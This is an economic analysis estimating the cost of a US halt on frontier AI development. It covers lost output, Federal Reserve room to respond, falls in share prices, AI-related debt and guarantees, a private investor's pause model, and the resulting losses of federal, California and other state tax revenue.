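The latest data show how little a boom in AI spending can add to GDP in a quarter of fast growth. The Commerce Department's first estimate, on 29 October, put third-quarter growth at 3.4 per cent. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 per cent and investment in software at 9.6 per cent. On 25 November the department raised its estimate to 4.3 per cent, mainly because companies had invested more and households had spent more than it first thought (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

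Imports also rose, which took 2.58 percentage points off growth, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reports that analysts at the firm Euler attribute about 1.5 of those points to AI equipment. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors and finds them about equal. By that measure, AI added almost nothing to growth in the fastest quarter in three years.

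The true figure was probably above zero, because Econbrowser's comparison leaves out data-centre buildings and power stations, which American crews built. Some of the imports may also have gone into storage, because companies were buying ahead of new tariffs, according to Kommersant. In the first estimate, inventories were the main reason growth had picked up from the second quarter, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

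### What a halt would remove in its first year

In the previous section's low, middle and high cases, first-year orders for AI equipment fell by 1.5, 15 and 45 per cent. The quickest way to estimate the lost output is to multiply these falls by AI's net contribution to growth. If that contribution is 0.7 percentage points, the loss is 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3 points. Hatzius's figure gives a loss of zero in all three cases, which can't be right, because cancelling building work lowers output even in a year when AI spending is not growing.

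The percentages should apply to the full level of spending rather than to its contribution to growth, which reflects only the increase since the year before. A halt would also cancel the orders that would have kept spending at the previous year's level. Furman estimates spending at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. If American producers supply a quarter of it, their share is $210 billion, and they would lose about $3 billion, $32 billion or $95 billion of that, depending on which percentage applies.

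Estimates based on equipment spending leave out the banned research itself, which also counts as investment. OpenAI's computing bill for 2026 is roughly $50 billion, and Anthropic's is about $18 billion if spending continues at its first-half rate. If Google, Meta and SpaceXAI together spend as much as those two combined, the total for the five developers is about $136 billion, or 0.4 per cent of GDP. In the three cases, 2.5, 25 and 60 per cent of that computing would have no other use.

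| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in orders for AI equipment and buildings | 1.5% | 15% | 45% |
| Lost American construction and equipment | $3 billion | $32 billion | $95 billion |
| Lost research computing | $3 billion | $34 billion | $82 billion |
| Total, as a share of GDP | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

In the middle case, GDP is about 0.2 per cent lower for a year. The November revision of third-quarter growth, from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent, changed the level of GDP by about the same amount.

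The table excludes the researchers' salaries, on the assumption that most researchers would soon find other work. The calculations are also based on the assumption that American orders would fall in the same proportion as orders worldwide. American orders might fall further, since all five developers are American. However, some of the computing is done in foreign data centres, and stopping it would not reduce American output.

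The mix of cancelled orders could matter as much as their total. Furman assumes that about 90 per cent of computer spending goes abroad, compared with 10 per cent of construction spending. Cancelling $10 billion of orders would therefore cost American producers $1 billion if the orders were for servers and $9 billion if they were for buildings. Companies that no longer had reason to train new models would probably cancel chips first and finish the buildings already under construction, so the halt would affect construction workers later than chipmakers.

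The table shows the direct loss, before anyone adjusts. Construction workers who lose their jobs spend less in local shops, which adds to the loss, but many of them move to other sites, which offsets some of it. Econbrowser notes that the wider effects of equipment spending may be small in the short run, because so little of the equipment is made domestically.

Furman's model gives a rough ceiling for these wider effects. If the whole data-centre boom ended and investors also lost their gains on AI shares, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. In the model, a bust is nearly the boom in reverse, only faster. Real busts can be worse when borrowers default.

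### What the Federal Reserve could offset

The Federal Reserve would have more room to respond than it has had in many downturns. In late November 2026 its policy rate was between 3.75 and 4 per cent, consumer prices had risen by 3.8 per cent in a year against a target of 2 per cent, and investors expected it to raise rates in December and again in January. In the middle case it might simply skip one of those increases, while in the high case it would probably have to cut rates.

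Housing would benefit early. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that high mortgage rates had hurt housing investment, which had fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Some of the crews building data centres could build homes instead.

A halt would also ease inflation directly. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that data-centre demand had pushed up the prices of memory chips and other parts, and that these increases, together with higher software prices, were large enough to raise headline inflation. Lower chip prices would make it easier to cut interest rates. A halt would not affect tariffs or the war with Iran, which were also raising prices.

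Developers could stop ordering within weeks of a ban, but lower interest rates usually take a year or more to have their full effect on spending. Cheaper mortgages elsewhere would also do little for a town that depends on one large construction site. Lower rates can raise demand for other goods, but they can't supply the models that the law stops companies from training.

### The capital that nobody installs

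The lost demand is temporary, because workers and factories find other customers. The loss of capital starts more slowly and lasts longer. In the middle case, companies would install about $126 billion less in the first year (15 per cent of $840 billion), and the country would have that much less computing capacity in the following years.

The import adjustment no longer reduces the loss at this stage. An imported server adds almost nothing to GDP in the year it arrives, but the computing it then provides counts as American output for as long as it runs. The chip in the previous section's example, which rented for $2.50 an hour, earned back about a third of its cost each year after running costs. If the missing capital had earned the same return, the loss would be about $42 billion a year, or a little over 0.1 per cent of GDP.

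About $25 billion of that would only have covered wear on equipment that lasts five years. The remaining $17 billion is closer to the country's real loss, and even that is too high if the companies invested the money profitably elsewhere. Most of the servers not bought in the first year would have been scrapped within five or six years anyway, but if the halt continued, each year's cancelled orders would add to the gap.

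Carpinelli and her co-authors give figures that imply the capital is far more valuable. They calculate that a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, with running costs of about $0.2 million. At those rates, $126 billion of equipment would earn at least $179 billion a year, more than four times the estimate above. But they use the cloud companies' quoted prices and assume that every rack is always rented out. Large customers negotiate discounts, and a halt would remove some of the largest customers, so companies would cancel the racks they expected to earn least.

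### Would the United States be in recession without AI spending?

Furman's figure of 0.1 per cent growth without technology investment did much to spread the idea that AI spending alone was keeping the country out of recession. A common rule of thumb defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, but the American committee that dates recessions looks for a significant and widespread decline in activity lasting more than a few months.

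The quarterly figures do not meet even the simpler test. In the revised data charted in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), the two weakest quarters were the first and last of 2025, with growth of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. Subtracting a net AI contribution of 0.3 points from the first and 0.7 from the last makes both negative, at −0.2 and −0.5 per cent, but the two quarters between them had solid growth. Growth in early 2026 was 2.1 per cent, and would still have been about 1.4 per cent without the 0.73 points that Federal Reserve staff attribute to AI.

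The conclusion is the same without adjusting for imports. Technology investment added about 1.4 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025, and subtracting all of it leaves growth of −1.3 per cent. The same method leaves growth of more than 3 per cent in the second quarter. Spreading Knightley's broadest measure evenly over the following year subtracts about one point from growth in each quarter, and again only the last quarter of 2025 becomes negative.

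Subtracting AI's contribution from GDP growth also exaggerates the case for a recession, since it assumes that nothing would have taken AI's place. Consumer spending contributed more to growth than AI in each of the first three quarters of 2025, according to Carpinelli and her co-authors. Interest rates would probably also have been lower with less demand from data centres. Furman's model, which accounts for this, puts GDP in late 2026 only 0.6 per cent lower without the building boom and the accompanying rise in share prices. Knightley told Khaleej Times that slower technology investment "wouldn't be a disaster" because the drag from trade would also shrink.

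A sudden halt is more dangerous than never having had the boom, because the whole loss could come within a few months. If the high case's 0.5 per cent of GDP disappeared over two quarters, it would take about one point off the annualised growth rate in each quarter. A loss of that size would have slowed the American economy from 2.2 per cent growth to just over 1 per cent in the spring of 2026, and would have made it shrink at the end of 2025, when it was growing at 0.2 per cent.

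## Falling share prices and financial instability

A halt would affect share prices before any developer cancelled an order, because share prices depend on the profits that investors expect for many years ahead. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, up from about a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). The index accounts for around half the value of the world's listed shares.

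Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the summer of 2026, the S&P 500 rose by 90 per cent and American households' financial assets grew from $109 trillion to $142 trillion, according to Knightley. If the index is worth about $70 trillion and foreigners hold a fifth of it, Americans own about $28 trillion of AI shares, directly or through pension funds, or roughly a fifth of their financial assets. Most of these shares belong to the well-off, since the top fifth of households by income hold 72 per cent of the country's wealth.

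### The debt behind the data centres

The largest AI companies could pay for their investment out of cash flow until 2025, but they have borrowed heavily since. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's finding that borrowing for advanced computing in 2026 had reached $680 billion by October. That was nearly a third of the investment-grade debt (debt that rating agencies consider fairly safe) issued that year by companies outside finance. *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (Habertürk, 2026) puts such borrowing at $130 billion for the whole of 2023, and the outstanding public debt for advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion.

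These totals leave out much of the private credit, which is money that funds lend directly to companies. The OECD estimates that private credit's share of the financing for AI investment rose from 9 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025.

Special-purpose companies also do some of the borrowing, which keeps it off the technology companies' balance sheets. Each one is set up to own a single project. It raises some money from investors, borrows the rest, builds a data centre and leases it to a hyperscaler. The hyperscaler does not record the loan as its own debt, but it has promised years of rent and may have guaranteed the loan or the resale value of the chips. According to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), seven large technology companies had less than $1 trillion of debt on their balance sheets in the second quarter of 2026, but more than $2 trillion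 of guarantees and contract commitments and almost $1 trillion of leases that had yet to start.

Under a halt, these guarantees would fall due just as hyperscalers' income from renting chips to developers was falling. Suppose a special-purpose company has borrowed $8 billion towards buildings and chips that cost $10 billion, and a hyperscaler has guaranteed the loan. If a halt cuts the resale value to $6 billion and the tenant stops paying, the hyperscaler owes the lenders the $2 billion that a sale would not cover.

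Most hyperscalers could afford many such payments, because they have little debt for their size and high credit ratings. The AI companies they have invested in are financially weaker. According to Realtid's *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader*, the IMF counted 14 deals since 2023 in which investors, mainly hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity into such companies, alongside $650 billion of debt. In return, the investors received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue from services and chip orders. If a halt ruined one of these companies, its backers would lose both their stake and the promised revenue.

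### Official warnings about a crash

The IMF, the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve have studied what would happen if AI shares fell because profits disappointed. This is the closest official work to a study of a halt. In the Bank of England's scenario, American shares fall by 45 per cent over six quarters, companies' borrowing rates rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to governments', and the dollar weakens. British GDP is 2.2 percentage points lower as a result. Falling share prices account for about 0.8 points of this (36 per cent), and higher borrowing costs for companies account for about 1.1 points (50 per cent). A halt that frightened lenders could therefore do more damage than one that hurt only shareholders. The effect on American GDP would probably be larger, because British share indices contain few AI companies.

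The IMF tested banks against a downturn caused by an AI slowdown and fragile bond markets. Their capital held up overall, but banks with 22 per cent of global banking assets proved weak, up from 18 per cent in the 2025 test, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. In the United States, the largest banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, their financing companies and utilities. The Federal Reserve thought the biggest technology companies might absorb losses that would otherwise spread, but added that their exposure could be much larger than their balance sheets suggest.

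All three institutions worry about investors who have bought shares with borrowed money. For example, a fund that promises twice the daily return of AI shares holds $200 of shares for every $100 of its investors' money. If the shares fall by 10 per cent, it has $180 of shares and only $80 of its investors' money left, so it must sell $20 of shares to bring its holdings back to twice its investors' money. Its sale pushes prices down further. Exchange-traded funds of this kind hold only about $200 billion in the United States, but hedge funds do something similar on a larger scale, and their borrowing from brokers to hold shares grew by around 40 per cent in a year.

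### McCluskey's model of an international pause

In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, a private investor, published a model of how a pause would affect share prices on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He built it partly to decide what to do with his own shares. In his scenario, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, capping it at roughly the level of the best AI systems of 2026. Spending on training falls by 90 per cent, and cheaper computing leads to some extra inference. AI progress slows to a fifth of its former pace, then continues from 2030 at half the pace it would have had without regulation.

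| | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor companies | $8 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Frontier developers | $3 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Whole index | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

Share prices of companies outside AI recover almost completely. McCluskey expects markets to overreact at first, partly because brokers would demand more collateral from investors who had borrowed to buy shares. He also expects interest rates in 2029 to be about 7 per cent with the pause and 11 per cent without it, and the lower rate would support share prices.

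The next table shows his results when he changed one assumption at a time and kept the rest at their median settings. In each row, the first figure is the immediate fall in the S&P 500, and the figure in brackets is the fall in the hyperscalers' shares.

| Assumption | Milder setting | Median | Harsher setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's importance to economic growth | 22.5% (26.8%) | 27.8% (34.1%) | 31.8% (40.4%) |
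| Share of AI's value that needs new training runs | 22.2% (26.3%) | 27.8% (34.1%) | 31.2% (38.9%) |
| Later progress: 75, 50 or 30 per cent of the unregulated pace | 24.5% (29.5%) | 27.8% (34.1%) | 30.3% (37.7%) |
| Yearly growth in computing: 40, 63 slowing to 40, or 80 per cent | 24.1% (29.0%) | 27.8% (34.1%) | 30.8% (38.4%) |
| Length of the pause: one, two or four years | 27.5% (33.7%) | 27.8% (34.1%) | 29.6% (36.7%) |
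| Easy gains still available to AI | 27.1% (33.2%) | 27.8% (34.1%) | 28.4% (34.9%) |

When he moved the first two assumptions together, the fall in the index ranged from 18.9 to 35.9 per cent.

A four-year pause does hardly more damage than a one-year pause because nearly all the lost revenue comes from slower progress afterwards. In McCluskey's forecasts, the AI industry loses about $1.8 trillion during a two-year pause and $543 trillion in total by 2040, so only a third of one per cent of the loss falls within the pause. The model therefore mainly measures the effect of lasting regulation.

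The forecasts are also extremely high. Without a pause, GDP growth rises to 30 per cent a year by 2040 and AI revenue reaches $200 trillion, more than the world produces today. McCluskey presents the growth figure as what he thinks markets will believe in 2028. Investors would lose less if a halt came before they believed it. The model also implies that AI companies would lose $840 trillion in value, almost twelve times the value of the entire index, so the falls in the first table can't follow directly from that figure.

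A cruder calculation gives a somewhat smaller fall. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) found that the typical AI share cost 31 times the next year's expected profit, against 19 times for the broader index. If a halt removed that premium but did not change next year's expected profits, AI shares would fall by 39 per cent. AI shares make up half the S&P 500, so the index would fall by about 19 per cent.

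Two of McCluskey's results should hold for a unilateral halt. Shares in chipmakers and frontier developers would still fall further than the rest of the market, and companies with little connection to AI would still recover most of their losses. The size of each fall is much less certain, because his pause applies to every country. If only the United States stopped, its frontier developers would lose customers to foreign rivals and might never win them back, so their shares could fall by more than 69 per cent. Nvidia might lose less than he estimates, provided it could sell more chips abroad. Interest rates would fall by less, because other countries would still be borrowing to build data centres, so they would do less to support American share prices.

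His figure for chipmakers also looks high compared with the fall in orders calculated earlier. In the middle case, orders drop by 15 per cent in the first year and are then about 10 per cent below their old path. Chipmakers would lose half their value only if investors also stopped expecting most of the industry's future growth.

### From share prices to spending

The main direct way a fall in share prices reduces output is through the wealth effect. Knightley assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each dollar of the $33 trillion their financial assets gained after 2022. That gives about $500 billion of extra spending over the period, or $144 billion a year, which is 0.44 per cent of GDP.

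Knightley adapted his figure of 1.5 cents of spending per extra dollar of wealth from a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, which found that the top fifth of households by income spend only 0.8 cents of each extra dollar and the others about 7.5 cents. If the top fifth receive 90 per cent of the gains, the average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 7.5, or about 1.5 cents. But Knightley spreads this spending over three and a half years, whereas economists usually quote such rates per year. If the 1.5 cents is an annual rate, the same gains would support about $500 billion of spending every year, or 1.5 per cent of GDP.

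Bigot and Espic (2026) attribute about half of the 2 per cent growth in consumption in 2025 to rising wealth, which also points to a larger effect, according to Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026). Households' real wealth grew by 5 per cent that year, or about $8.5 trillion, from roughly $170 trillion. The half attributed to wealth equals 1 per cent of consumption, a little over $200 billion, so households spent about 2.5 cents more for each dollar of wealth they gained.

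The table below applies both rates, per year, to falls of 10 per cent and 28 per cent, the second of which is close to McCluskey's median. It uses his figure of $72 trillion for the index and assumes that foreigners hold a fifth of the shares.

| | 10% fall | 28% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of the index | $7.2 trillion | $20.2 trillion |
| Part borne by Americans | $5.8 trillion | $16.1 trillion |
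| Lost spending a year at 1.5 cents | $86 billion | $242 billion |
| Lost spending a year at 2.5 cents | $144 billion | $403 billion |
| Lost spending as a share of GDP | 0.3–0.4% | 0.7–1.2% |

Output would fall by less than spending, because part of the cut in spending would fall on imports. Households would cut back over several quarters, and if share prices recovered as McCluskey expects, the yearly loss of spending would shrink to between 0.5 and 0.8 per cent of GDP.

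Econbrowser reaches a higher figure for a milder shock. It calculates that a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 in the second half of 2026 would leave household wealth flat over the year and take about two thirds of a percentage point off GDP growth. But it compares this with a year in which wealth grows by another 5 per cent, so the figure includes the loss of spending that households would have done out of those gains.

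Foreign shareholders would lose about $1.4 trillion in the first column and $4 trillion in the second, which would have little effect on American spending. However, the table omits Americans' losses on their shares in TSMC, Samsung and ASML, which would also fall.

Only the lost output is a resource cost, and it would be smaller if the Federal Reserve responded. The $20 trillion is a paper loss. Someone about to retire would be worse off, but a 25-year-old who saves every month could buy shares at lower prices. The government would collect less capital gains tax, but that is a transfer to the people who would have paid it.

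The fall in share prices reflects lower expected profits, and some of the forgone profits would be a real loss to the country. If Nvidia earns less because a better model is never built, the people who would have used that model also lose. But if it earns less because chips rent for less, its loss is largely a transfer to the customers who rent them. Some of the profits built into share prices might never have been earned even without a halt, in which case the halt only makes prices fall sooner.

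### Market reactions in 2025 and 2026

Investors have reacted to several events that changed expectations about AI, though they have yet to face a national halt. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said it had trained cheaply, and investors concluded that developers might need fewer chips. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent in a day, which cut its market value by almost $600 billion. The S&P 500 fell by only about 1.5 per cent, and Nvidia's shares were back at a record high by the summer.

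The events of August and September 2026 were closer to a halt. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in late September that the company had paused training of its latest models. Sanders introduced his bill in September. AI shares swung widely during this period amid fears of slower development, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*, but no estimate seems to separate the effect of these events from that of other news. Other news soon outweighed any effect they had, since Nvidia reached a record value of $5.78 trillion on 6 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. OpenAI's pauses also left its rivals free to carry on, and investors probably gave the bill little chance of becoming law.

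The market's reaction to the November elections is harder to interpret. Share prices rose on 4 November, the day after the vote. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell by about 4.4 per cent and the chip index by around 12 per cent, according to Financial Express' *$1 trillion tech wipeout*. Investors feared that newly elected Democrats would tighten the rules on AI and slow data-centre construction, but they were also worried about the returns on AI spending, and the chipmaker Qualcomm had just published a disappointing forecast.

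Fear of a halt probably explains only a small part of this fall. When news makes an event more likely, share prices should move by roughly the increase in its probability multiplied by its full effect. If a halt would cut the index by 28 per cent, investors would have had to raise their estimate of its probability by 16 percentage points in one day to account for the whole fall. That seems unlikely, because a president opposed to mandatory licensing could veto the law.

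On 5 November, chip shares fell about four times as much as the average for the hyperscalers Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. In McCluskey's model, chip shares fall only 1.6 times as much as the hyperscalers. If investors reacted to a halt in the same way as they did that day, his estimated fall for the hyperscalers would be too large relative to his estimate for chips. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, especially when there was so much other news.

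Share prices fell sharply again on 20 November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and while investors were still anxious about AI spending. The S&P 500 lost 3.7 per cent, which left it more than 10 per cent below its October high (Gupta, *Nvidia stock crash*). This was about the size of the smaller fall in the table above, and the financial system coped with it. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes spillovers between markets as limited, although sales by indebted investors amplified some of the moves. Prices have since partly recovered.

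### A sudden halt or a phased one

Advance notice would not spare shareholders much of the loss. If investors believed a ban would start in two years, they would mark down AI shares at once, and the companies would keep only the profits they could earn before the ban.

Advance notice can break the fall in share prices into smaller steps. Suppose a halt would cut a share index from 100 to 72, and investors think a halt is 10 per cent likely when a bill appears, 40 per cent likely after a committee vote and certain once the bill passes. The index would then fall by about 8 points at the vote and 17 points when the bill passes. An investor who holds $3 of shares for every $1 of their own money would lose 84 per cent of that money in a single 28 per cent fall. If the two steps were months apart, the investor could sell some shares or raise more money after the first.

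Advance notice of a halt would help lenders and builders more than shareholders. Companies could finish the data centres under construction, stop ordering chips they would not need, and renegotiate leases before anyone missed a payment. In the Bank of England's scenario, higher borrowing costs did more harm than falling share prices, so advance notice could remove a large part of the economic cost.

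But a distant start date would encourage developers to buy chips and train the largest models they could before the deadline. The country would then enter the halt with more surplus equipment and more powerful models. Lawmakers could avoid most of this by immediately capping training runs at their current size and then lowering the cap in stages.

The Sanders–Casar pause would take effect without notice, but its lack of an end date may be a bigger problem for lenders. If they know that training will resume in two years, they can postpone a borrower's payments until then, but an open-ended pause gives them no basis for setting a new repayment schedule.

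## Lost tax revenue

Governments would bear part of any fall in output, pay and share prices, because they tax all three. The earlier estimates already include this lost revenue, so adding it would count it twice. When a company's taxable profit falls by $100, the federal government loses $21 and the shareholders lose $79. The government's share is still worth estimating separately, because a government that loses revenue has to borrow, cut services or raise other taxes, and some states depend on AI far more than the country as a whole does.

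### Salaries and share awards

Revenue from tax on ordinary salaries would not fall much as long as the researchers stayed in the country and found other work. If 10,000 of them moved from jobs paying $800,000 a year to jobs paying $400,000, their taxable pay would fall by $4 billion a year, and the federal government would lose about $1.5 billion of revenue at its top rate of 37 per cent. If they all lived in California, the state would lose roughly another $0.4 billion.

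Tax revenue from share awards is more exposed because it depends on the share price. Large technology companies pay many employees partly in restricted stock units, promises of shares delivered in instalments, often every quarter. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, explains that the shares count as ordinary income at their price on the day the employee receives them. An engineer due 1,000 shares therefore pays tax on $100,000 if they trade at $100 that day, and on $66,000 if the price has fallen by 34 per cent.

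Share awards at California's technology companies accounted for 13 per cent of the state's income tax withholding in 2026, up from around 5 per cent in 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic IPO delivers US$1 billion income tax boost to California* (2026). California collects about 70 per cent of its income tax through withholding. In May, the Legislative Analyst's Office put total income tax for 2025–26 at $152.4 billion in *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). Share awards therefore bring in about $14 billion a year. If the companies' shares fell by 34 per cent, as the hyperscalers' do in McCluskey's model, the state would lose nearly $5 billion of that.

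Higher corporate tax would offset part of the federal government's lost income tax. If California collects about 10 per cent of these stock awards in tax, they are worth roughly $140 billion a year. A 34 per cent fall in their value would remove $47 billion of taxable pay and $17 billion of federal income tax. Employers deduct the awards at the same share price used to tax employees, so their taxable profits would rise by $47 billion and they would owe up to $10 billion more in corporate tax. The net federal loss would be $7–8 billion. This estimate excludes Microsoft and Amazon, which have their headquarters in Washington State, but includes Apple, whose shares depend less on AI.

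Some private companies give employees their shares only after listing on a stock exchange, so several years of tax can fall due at once. The Legislative Analyst's Office attributes $1 billion of California income tax to Anthropic's November 2026 listing, which raised about $81.3 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO delivers tax jackpot*. The $1 billion is less than half a per cent of the state's annual budget.

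Other listings may bring in less. The Next Web points out that many SpaceX employees received shares just for staying in their jobs and had paid tax on them for years before the company listed. OpenAI has let holders sell $6.6 billion of shares privately, which also brings some of the tax forward. A halt that spoiled a listing would cost the state this kind of windfall only once.

### Capital gains

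Most of the paper losses from a fall in share prices would never reduce tax revenue. Investors owe capital gains tax only when they sell at a profit, pension funds generally owe none, and heirs owe nothing on gains made before the owner died. By the previous section's estimates, Americans would lose $5.8 trillion if the S&P 500 fell 10 per cent and $16.1 trillion if it fell 28 per cent. Suppose a third of those shares are in taxable accounts, and their owners would have sold half of them in their lifetimes. At the top tax rate of 23.8 per cent, the federal government would then lose about $230 billion in the first case and $640 billion in the second.

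The federal government would lose this money once, over the years in which the owners would have sold their shares, and would get much of it back if share prices recovered. But the losses could be large in the first years. The State of California's *May Revision* puts the state's capital gains in 2025 at 8 per cent of personal income. In the past 30 years, they had otherwise reached that share only during the dot-com boom, the housing bubble of the mid-2000s and the pandemic surge. After each of those periods, markets fell by at least 20 per cent and capital gains dropped substantially.

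### California's budget

California taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, and its richest 1 per cent pay nearly half of its income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025). When California raised its revenue forecast in January 2026, higher capital gains added $21.2 billion and higher withholding added $13.3 billion.

*The 2027-28 Budget* (November 2026), by California's Legislative Analyst's Office, models a stock market that peaks at the end of 2026 and crashes during 2027. Riquelmy, in *California advised to watch for stock market bust when budgeting*, reports that the state would then run annual deficits of around $35 billion from 2028–29 to 2030–31. In the main forecast, the annual deficit rises from about $15 billion to almost $20 billion over the same years, so a crash would add $15–20 billion a year to it.

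The revenue loss is larger than those deficits because California's constitution ties some spending, mainly on schools, to revenue. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) calculated in February that about $5 billion of extra revenue would improve the budget by only $2.5 billion. If the formulas work the same way when revenue falls, the crash costs California $30–40 billion of revenue a year, or 20 to 27 per cent of the income tax that the office had forecast for 2028–29.

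Even that may understate the fall, because the main forecast is deliberately cautious. Sisney (2026) calculates that revenue would finish about $30 billion above the June projections over three fiscal years if it kept beating them at its recent pace (*Taxes $7.7 billion ahead of forecast since April*). The Legislative Analyst's Office expects it to finish only $11 billion above them. The state's finance department is also more optimistic than the Legislative Analyst's Office. Its spokesman, H.D. Palmer, told the Los Angeles Times that revenue was still surging and that voters had just allowed the state to save more of it (*State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California*, 2026).

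The share of the loss caused by a halt depends on what the stock market would have done without one. California's Legislative Analyst's Office thinks AI shares are probably in a speculative bubble. If it is right, the state will lose much of this revenue anyway, and a halt would only make the loss come sooner. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management warns in its *Consensus Revenue Forecast* (2026) that its state's income tax revenue has also become more dependent on stock market gains.

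### Why corporate tax could rise at first

The data-centre boom has so far brought in little corporate tax from the companies doing the building. Hindustan Times' *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks* notes that the 2025 tax law restored the immediate deduction for equipment. A company can therefore subtract the whole price of a server from its profits in the year it starts using it. The same law lets companies deduct domestic research at once instead of over five years. Meta told investors in October 2025 that, because of the law, it expected to pay significantly less federal tax in cash for the rest of that year and in later years. Nvidia, which sells the equipment, paid about $15 billion of income tax in cash in the year to January 2025.

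Suppose an American company buys $1 billion of Nvidia chips. Deducting the full price cuts its federal tax by $210 million. If Nvidia makes 60 cents of profit on each dollar of sales and pays the full 21 per cent rate, it owes $126 million in tax on the sale. The government is $84 million worse off that year than if the company had cancelled the order.

In the middle case from the earlier sections, the four largest hyperscalers cut their capital spending by $105 billion. If 70 per cent of the cut is in the United States and 60 per cent of that US share is equipment, they lose $44 billion of deductions and owe about $9 billion more tax. Nvidia's $29 billion of lost sales reduces tax revenue by almost $4 billion, so the government collects a net gain of nearly $6 billion in the first year. In the high case, the net gain is about $17 billion. Both estimates hold only if the hyperscalers have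 enough taxable profit to use all their deductions.

The gain would not last if the cancelled equipment would have been profitable. The chip in the earlier example costs $40,000 and earns about $67,000 over five years at a rent of $2.50 an hour. Its owner saves $8,400 of tax at the start and pays about $14,100 later, so the government collects a net $5,700. At a rent of $1.50 an hour, the chip earns only $37,000 and the government loses about $600. Companies would cancel their least profitable orders first, so the lasting loss of corporate tax could be small.

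Ending the research deduction would also raise little extra tax revenue in the short run, at least from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have built up large losses, and if a halt made them profitable, they could use those losses to offset up to 80 per cent of each year's taxable profit.

California bases a company's state corporate tax on the share of its sales made to customers in the state (Legislative Analyst's Office, *California Economy and Taxes*, 2026). A halt would therefore reduce this tax mainly by reducing what AI companies earn from Californian customers, wherever the companies do their research.

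### Data centres and their exemptions

Most states have already given up the largest tax they could charge on a data centre, the sales tax on its equipment. Good Jobs First, a nonprofit critical of corporate subsidies, counted 37 states that offer exemptions, 14 of which do not regularly publish the total cost, according to Biz New Orleans' *Louisiana Lands $81.6B in Data Centers but Tax Break Total Unknown*. The exemptions have cost far more than lawmakers expected. Virginia forecast that its exemption would cost $56.6 million in 2021, but by 2025 the cost had reached an estimated $1.9 billion, according to The Commonwealth Institute. *Data center tax breaks cost Ohio schools* (Halbert, 2026) reports that Ohio's exemption cost nearly $1.6 billion in 2025.

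These sums measure the tax that states would have collected if companies had bought the same equipment without an exemption, so they are not savings from a halt. If a company cancels a server, the state collects no sales tax on it, with or without an exemption. A halt would save states money only where they pay cash subsidies or grant credits that a company can set against other taxes. Because of the exemptions, however, states would lose less tax revenue in a halt.

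Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission found that from 2014 to 2023 the state got back about 48 cents in other taxes for each dollar it gave up through the exemption. If orders fell by 15 per cent, as in the middle case, Virginia's $1.9 billion exemption would shrink by $285 million and, at that rate, the state would lose about $137 million of other revenue.

Georgia gets back less of the tax it exempts. A state evaluation compared $474.2 million of tax forgone in 2025 with $41.5 million of revenue from building that the exemption had caused. The comparison leaves out data centres that companies would have built anyway, which a halt could also stop. These make up about 70 per cent of construction, according to research cited in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools* (2026). If they produce revenue at the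 same rate, Georgia collects about $138 million from all its data centres, or 29 cents for each dollar exempted.

Much of this revenue comes from construction. A typical data centre in Virginia employs about 1,500 people at the peak of construction and 50 once it is running, so the state would lose far more income tax from a cancelled project than from a finished data centre left idle.

Property tax revenue would decline more slowly. Counties could keep taxing existing data centre buildings, but many also tax the computers inside, which lose value quickly. A county that taxes $5 billion of new servers at 2 per cent collects $100 million in the first year and very little by the sixth unless the owner replaces them. Owners who switched from training models to running existing ones would still replace some of their servers.

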